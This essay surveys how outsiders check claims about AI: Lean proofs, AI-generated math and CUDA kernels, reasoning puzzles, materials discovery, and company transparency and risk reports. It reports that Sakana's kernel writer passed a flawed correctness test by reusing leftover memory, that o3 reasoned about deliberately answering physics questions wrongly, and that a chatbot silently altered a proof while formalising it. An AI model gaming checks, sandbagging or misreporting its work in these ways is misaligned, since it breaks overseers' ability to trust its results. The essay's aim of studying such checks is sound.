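Lean's editor marks a finished theorem with two blue ticks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof is incomplete. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading code and recommends stricter checks for both.

One check is to list the axioms behind a theorem. Lean has three standard axioms, and a gap in the proof shows up as an extra one. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why this matters. The firm found a function for cutting up text that gave one answer in Lean's logic and another when compiled and run. From that contradiction it could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof got blue ticks. The kernel was not at fault, and the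 list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

The strictest check uses a tool called comparator. The reader writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and the tool checks whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement. The reader still has to state the theorem correctly.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it.

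A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof is then accepted. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced such a mistake into Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with one that used this subtraction. The pair 3 and 3 then satisfied the new requirement for every even number from 6 upward, and the proof passed all six kernel checks, although the pair was correct for only one of the 999,998 targets.

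How hard a statement is to read depends on how much of the mathematics Lean's main library already defines. For one of OpenAI's results about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the statement takes nine lines and uses the library's definition. For the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable when a slip would probably have made the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but a proof gives no protection against a slip like the one in Karazoupis's experiment.

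Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced an earlier and much larger release of 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with code could easily have assumed it did. Of the papers without Lean code, OpenAI has withdrawn three because of a sign error.

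Checking can also require powerful hardware. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. Xena reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The theorem, the written proof and the intended problem

A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as x = 0 shows. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

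Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the written proof controls a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker lemma. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who reuses an intermediate step from the written proof may be relying on a statement that has not been formally checked.

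The same result also raised the question of whether OpenAI had solved the right problem, which a proof checker can't answer. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett explains that the proof makes a fluid's speed become infinite by applying a contrived external force. The official prize problem allows such a force, so the proof solves it. Most specialists wanted to know whether the speed can become infinite without one, and three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case.

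The ETH refutation is correct but even further from practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design would not beat the best existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The advantage grows slowly because n is multiplied in the exponent by log log n/√(log n), which shrinks very slowly as n increases. With logarithms to base 2, this factor is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.16 for 2⁶⁰⁰⁰.

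The theoretical consequences are also narrower than the news might suggest. Many results showed that some other problem is hard if ETH is true. Those results no longer give a reason to believe that the problems are hard, but the problems may still be hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* how to base such results on a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute.

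A set of published proofs can't show how often the system succeeds, either. Even if every proof were correct, the release would look the same whether the model had tried 400 problems or 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 in the October release, a rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which makes the rate for those about 6%. OpenAI disclosed the total in this case, but it published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

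### The AI CUDA Engineer

A program is almost as easy to check as a proof, provided the tester compares its output with the right answer and times it fairly. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an AI system that writes kernels (unrelated to Lean's kernel), which are small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common operations in PyTorch, the standard software for training models, and released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

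Within about a day, users had found that some of the published kernels didn't work. One kernel, for multiplying triangular matrices, had a claimed speed-up of about 150 times. A user known as main_horse ran it and found it about three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a bug in the code.

Sakana's correctness test ran the PyTorch version first to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel and compared the two results. The faulty kernel passed because it could receive a block of memory that still held PyTorch's answer. If it then did little or no work, that answer was still there when the test compared the results. Running the new kernel first exposed the fault.

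A rough calculation would also have raised suspicion. About half the entries of a triangular matrix are zero, and skipping them when multiplying two such matrices reduces the arithmetic to about a sixth of the full amount. A 150-fold speed-up would therefore require the remaining arithmetic to run about 25 times faster than in PyTorch's heavily tuned code.

Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, apologized, and said it would tighten the tests and revise the paper. Later in 2025, Lange and colleagues at the company introduced a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The original fault was in the test program, so every speed-up measured with it became doubtful, including those of kernels that nobody had examined. But nobody could tell how many of the 17,000 kernels were bad from the handful that users tested,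 because users had started with the largest claimed speed-ups, where errors were most likely.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Outsiders can also check whether published test questions have answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, steadily increasing the size of each. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are now long out of date.

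In one of the puzzles, pairs made up of an actor and an agent have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. For the larger puzzles the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Every answer to those puzzles therefore counted as a failure, including a correct statement that the task was impossible. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can each be on either bank, which makes 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. A laptop can confirm that there is no solution almost at once by trying every legal crossing between them.

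Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the AI model Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen also argued that the models had failed at the Tower of Hanoi only because the answers were too long for their output limits. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of N discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that an answer would take about 5(2^N − 1)² tokens, or about 325,000 for eight discs, when the limit was 64,000.

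The formula was wrong because it counted the whole list of moves again at every step, whereas Apple had asked for one list at the end. Eight discs take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens at ten tokens a move. The list alone would exceed the 64,000-token output limit only with 13 or more discs, so the limit can explain failures on the tallest towers but not the collapse at around eight discs. Lawsen later wrote that the reply had begun as a joke and that it contained errors.

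Researchers had to run new tests to find out what the models could do on sound puzzles, since neither error shows this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. When they used only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in stages.

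The river result undermines Apple's use of size as a measure of difficulty. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a puzzle with 100 pairs only requires repeating a simple routine. A puzzle with three pairs and two seats needs only 11 moves but has no such routine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it in Apple's tests. Removing the impossible puzzles therefore doesn't improve the models' scores on the smaller ones. The Tower of Hanoi result supports a narrower version of Apple's finding, that these models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure even when their output limits allowed it.

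### GNoME's crystals

Checking materials results depends partly on expert judgment. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), by Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described GNoME, an AI system that had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. DeepMind released about 380,000 of them as the most stable. A crystal is stable here if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition. Anyone with enough computing time can repeat the calculation for a single crystal.

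The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the release in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found scant evidence of compounds that were credible, new and useful at the same time, though they didn't dispute that the approach was sound or that its compositions were generally credible. More than 18,000 entries, about 5%, contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and protactinium, which makes practical use very unlikely. Many others were trivial variations on known compounds. They found nothing strikingly novel, though they expected a list that long to contain something that was. They also objected to the word "materials", which they thought implied a demonstrated use.

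DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. The paper reports 736, or about 0.2% of the released list. This is good evidence that the method can predict compounds that exist, but little evidence that they are useful. Compounds that chemists made without GNoME's help confirm its predictions but aren't its discoveries. "Trivial" and "strikingly novel" are judgments by two experts who looked closely at only part of the list, so their review can't be used to estimate the share of worthwhile compounds.

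### The A-Lab's samples

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted compounds. In *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted (71%). Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software classified each attempt as a success or failure by comparing the resulting pattern of peaks with the pattern expected from the target.

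In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) went through the published X-ray patterns for 43 products reported by Szymanski and colleagues. The headline figure was 41, but Szymanski and colleagues had also counted two successes that came after small changes to the procedure. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the work had produced no new materials.

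Leeman and colleagues found four recurring problems, including poor automated fits to the X-ray data. In the most common one, the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, although similar elements in a real sample often share positions at random, which is called disorder. If a prediction puts magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regularly alternating places but the two are actually mixed at random, the product is an ordinary solid solution of a kind that chemists have known for decades. The two versions have the same composition and share their strongest X-ray peaks, but regular alternation should add some weaker ones. The team found no sign of the predicted order in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, so these were probably known, disordered compounds.

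Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a skilled person could analyse the X-ray data better. His reply defends the robotics, since the A-Lab did choose recipes and make samples with little human help, but not the count of new compounds, which depended on the weakest part of the analysis. The critics' conclusion is also limited, because missing peaks are strong evidence against an ordered structure only if the measurement was sensitive enough to detect them. The only way to resolve doubtful samples is to take new measurements of either the original powder or a fresh batch.

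## What is withheld, and whether corrections spread

Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's count of new compounds because Szymanski and colleagues had published their X-ray patterns. Companies that train frontier models rarely release equivalent material, and each kind of material they withhold prevents a different check.

| What companies often withhold | What outsiders then can't establish |
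|---|---|
| Abandoned training runs | Whether a scaling law also describes the runs that went badly |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Item-level results | Whether a small gap between two models is chance |
| Private test items | Whether the questions and answer keys are sound |
| Full reasoning text | Whether the model recognised a test or underperformed on purpose |
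| Unreleased models | How far the best internal model is ahead of the public ones |

Item-level results matter most when scores are close. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 390 (78%). From the averages alone, the gap of 2 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. But if the two models differed on only 20 questions, with A right on 15 of them and B on 5, A is probably better, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If they differed on 110 questions, split 60 to 50, the averages would be the same but the gap would again look like chance.

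A model's reasoning text can show whether a wrong answer was deliberate. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should get some wrong on purpose. Without the reasoning, those answers look like honest mistakes. To identify cheating, an analyst also needs the complete instructions, which show what the agent was not allowed to do.

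Some models never reach the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable of them was an internal model called Model 2, so outsiders had no outputs from it to reanalyse.

### The transparency index

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would be about 50, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

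Some companies became much less open by the index's measure. Among those scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM rose to 95. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies also tended to score poorly on training data. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's low scores show that a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model.

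Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. The models it assessed include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so its scores describe practice in 2025.

The Chinchilla paper of 2022 included much of what these companies now leave out. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the sizes and dimensions of 50 models, published their fitted formula and plotted the losses of hundreds of runs. Outside researchers used all of this to find the error in the fit.

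The system cards and risk reports that companies now publish about their leading models mostly concern behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's August report has sections on whether its models could act covertly, how the company monitors their internal use and how it isolates them during training. These subjects matter more to the public than technical details such as the width of a network layer. But readers can refit the numbers in a scaling chart, whereas an argument that monitoring works usually depends on incidents and test results that only the company has.

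### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. In October they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

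An outsider can apply METR's logistic formula to these four percentages, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges. This gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. Both horizons lie below the midpoint of the shorter range, so they are extrapolations, and no data are left over to test whether the logistic curve fits.

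A rough check also suggests that the rise is unlikely to be chance alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September instalment with the same main title, explains the method. It doesn't give the number of tasks, but its chart leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the November figures follow the same rule, the 46% has a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points. Even with only 50 sessions in each month, a rise from 23% to 46% would be 2.5 standard errors.

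The percentages can't show whether the agents improved, because the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Suppose these were the only two kinds of task and the agents' abilities never changed. If checks went from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47%.

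Outsiders also cannot check the labels. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI dropped the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were 30% of the total, a reported success rate of 46% would mean the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The report also counted some tasks as successful even though they needed human help, and over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

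If OpenAI published a table of the number of attempts, successes and uncertain outcomes by month, task type and task length, outsiders could apply October's success rates to March's mix of tasks and work out how much of the rise came from delegating different work. OpenAI wouldn't have to release any prompts for this, but checking the classifier would still require a sample of logs.

### Evidence that only METR saw

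In October 2026, METR reviewed the internal version of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who analysed the public version correctly would have viewed the monitoring too favourably. More careful statistics can't correct for this, because the public version doesn't indicate what the missing examples contain.

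METR's review was relatively lightweight, and METR relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

METR had far more access for its November assessment of Anthropic's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

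Readers can't choose between these figures for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help readers see how much they have to take on trust, but don't give them anything to recalculate.

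The public and private versions of a claim can also differ in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3.

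The difference matters because companies set thresholds for taking extra precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redaction doesn't always have this effect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

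### Reasons to withhold, and fuller releases

Withholding test questions protects the measurements by keeping the questions out of training data. Publishing logs can expose customers' messages or employees' work. A detailed account of what a monitoring system misses would help an attacker, and perhaps a misbehaving model, avoid detection.

Anthropic gave a different reason for its redactions in METR's assessment, saying they removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". People who fear a race between laboratories may welcome this, but a company would also want it for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. A company that chooses what to release also has an interest in how the result looks.

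Most of these reasons don't require complete secrecy. An evaluator can publish old test questions once it has replaced them, remove names from logs, or give counts instead of transcripts. Training details that would help a competitor are harder to release in any useful form. Giving an outside evaluator access to them may be the best option, although everyone else then has to trust that evaluator instead of checking the results themselves.

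Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which it argues can't create public accountability by itself. OpenAI wrote in September that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track how far AI is automating their own research.

Some projects release far more. The Pythia and OLMo teams published their training records, and their models appear in several of the reanalyses above. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code. But Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four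 months. Outsiders can therefore experiment on models fairly close to the frontier, but they seldom get the record of how those models were made.

Evaluation logs are also easier to get now that several leaderboards publish them, and Kirgis and colleagues point to open-source tools that store logs in a standard format.

### Do corrections travel?

When outsiders find an error, other researchers may keep using the old number. The Chinchilla refit raised the data exponent β from 0.28 to 0.37, yet two papers from 2026 cite the refit and still use 0.28.

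Czech and colleagues simulated Chinchilla with the old exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, which they correctly call "published". Their general argument about parabolas doesn't depend on these values, but the size of the bias in their example does. With the old exponents, the token count on their widest grid came out 5.1% too low. With the refit's exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the approximate formula for the parabola's shift gives a token count about 1.6% too high. Most of the bias in the example therefore comes from using exponents that the refit had already replaced.

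Kricheli and colleagues set the exponent β to 0.28 when a study doesn't report one. This default can change whether a study passes their test for sufficiently varied runs. A study with runs at 20 and 300 tokens per parameter passes if β is 0.28, because its measure of variety is 0.0132 and the pass mark is 0.0124. It fails if β is 0.37, because the measure is then 0.0109 and the pass mark is 0.0113. Only designs near the pass mark are affected.

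Two papers can't show how common the old value is. To find out, someone would have to take the papers that have cited Hoffmann and colleagues since 2024 and record which coefficients each one used. Counting citations of the refit would overstate how far the correction has spread, because both of these papers cite the refit but still use the old value. Other researchers have used the new values, including Pearce and Song, who ran their comparison with both sets of coefficients.

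The main obstacle is that Hoffmann and colleagues never issued an erratum, so a reader who checks the original paper finds the old coefficients and no warning. Once someone has put one of those coefficients, such as 0.28, into a script, other people can copy it without opening either paper. Tutorials can keep methods in use in the same way. Czech and colleagues describe biases in the IsoFLOP method and mention a tutorial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that teaches it.

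Researchers also have less reason to switch than the size of the error suggests. The practical advice, about 20 tokens per parameter, still holds after the correction, so someone who uses the old formula may never notice a problem. The refit also isn't a definitive replacement, because its β depends heavily on whether five unusual runs are included. A simulation that uses the original values is at least easy to compare with earlier ones.

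Corrections are more likely to spread when the original publisher changes the page people consult. METR published its recalculated time horizons on the page that carries the chart and recorded the change in an update log. OpenAI keeps a public revision history for its October mathematics papers, and The Rundown AI reports that the company revised fourteen of them the day after their release, besides the three it withdrew. Readers who go to the official copy see the current version, but anyone who downloaded a revised paper on the first day still has the old one.

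### Mistakes and motives of outsiders

Outsiders also make mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues had to soften their first verdict on the published Chinchilla formula, and Jones's post still presents his distorted model sizes as a correction. Outsiders can also benefit from finding faults, because a paper that overturns a famous result gets more attention than one that confirms it.

Most datasets allow many defensible analyses, which makes it easy to find a surprising result by accident. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure is usually lower because analyses of the same data overlap, but a reader who sees only the most striking analysis cannot adjust for the others.

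Employers and funders can also influence what researchers choose to audit, as the Cohere researchers' audit of Chatbot Arena illustrates. Czech and colleagues recommend replacing the method they criticize with their own fitting software. Kirgis and co-authors write that log analysis is necessary, and several of the co-authors work at organisations that build tools for it. These interests do not make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to prefer the parts that others can recalculate.

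Disclosing a conflict of interest helps, especially when someone without that conflict checks the work. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) state in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Kevin Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies they scored. The team had finalized the scores before he started, he took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

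Shared code is the most practical safeguard against accidental errors. Czech and colleagues published the scripts they used to extract the Llama 3 points, and Kricheli and colleagues released their code and trained models. Other people can rerun such work and look for misread axes or dropped data. Code helps less against selective analysis, because it may contain only the analyses the researchers decided to keep.

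Fixing a protocol in advance, as Kricheli and colleagues did, addresses selective analysis more directly. This is harder for a reanalysis than for a new experiment, because the data are already public and the analyst has often seen the chart that raised the suspicion. In that case, the analyst can run all the reasonable variations and report the full range of results, as METR did in reporting 1.1 to 2.9.

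It also helps to ask the original team before announcing a fault, since a short exchange may clear it up, as it did for Jones and Besiroglu. Sun and Xiao, whose software could search thousands of papers for suspicious charts, describe the values it recovers as "candidates for human review, never accusations". A mismatch may come from fraud, a plotting mistake by the authors, or a label the software misread.
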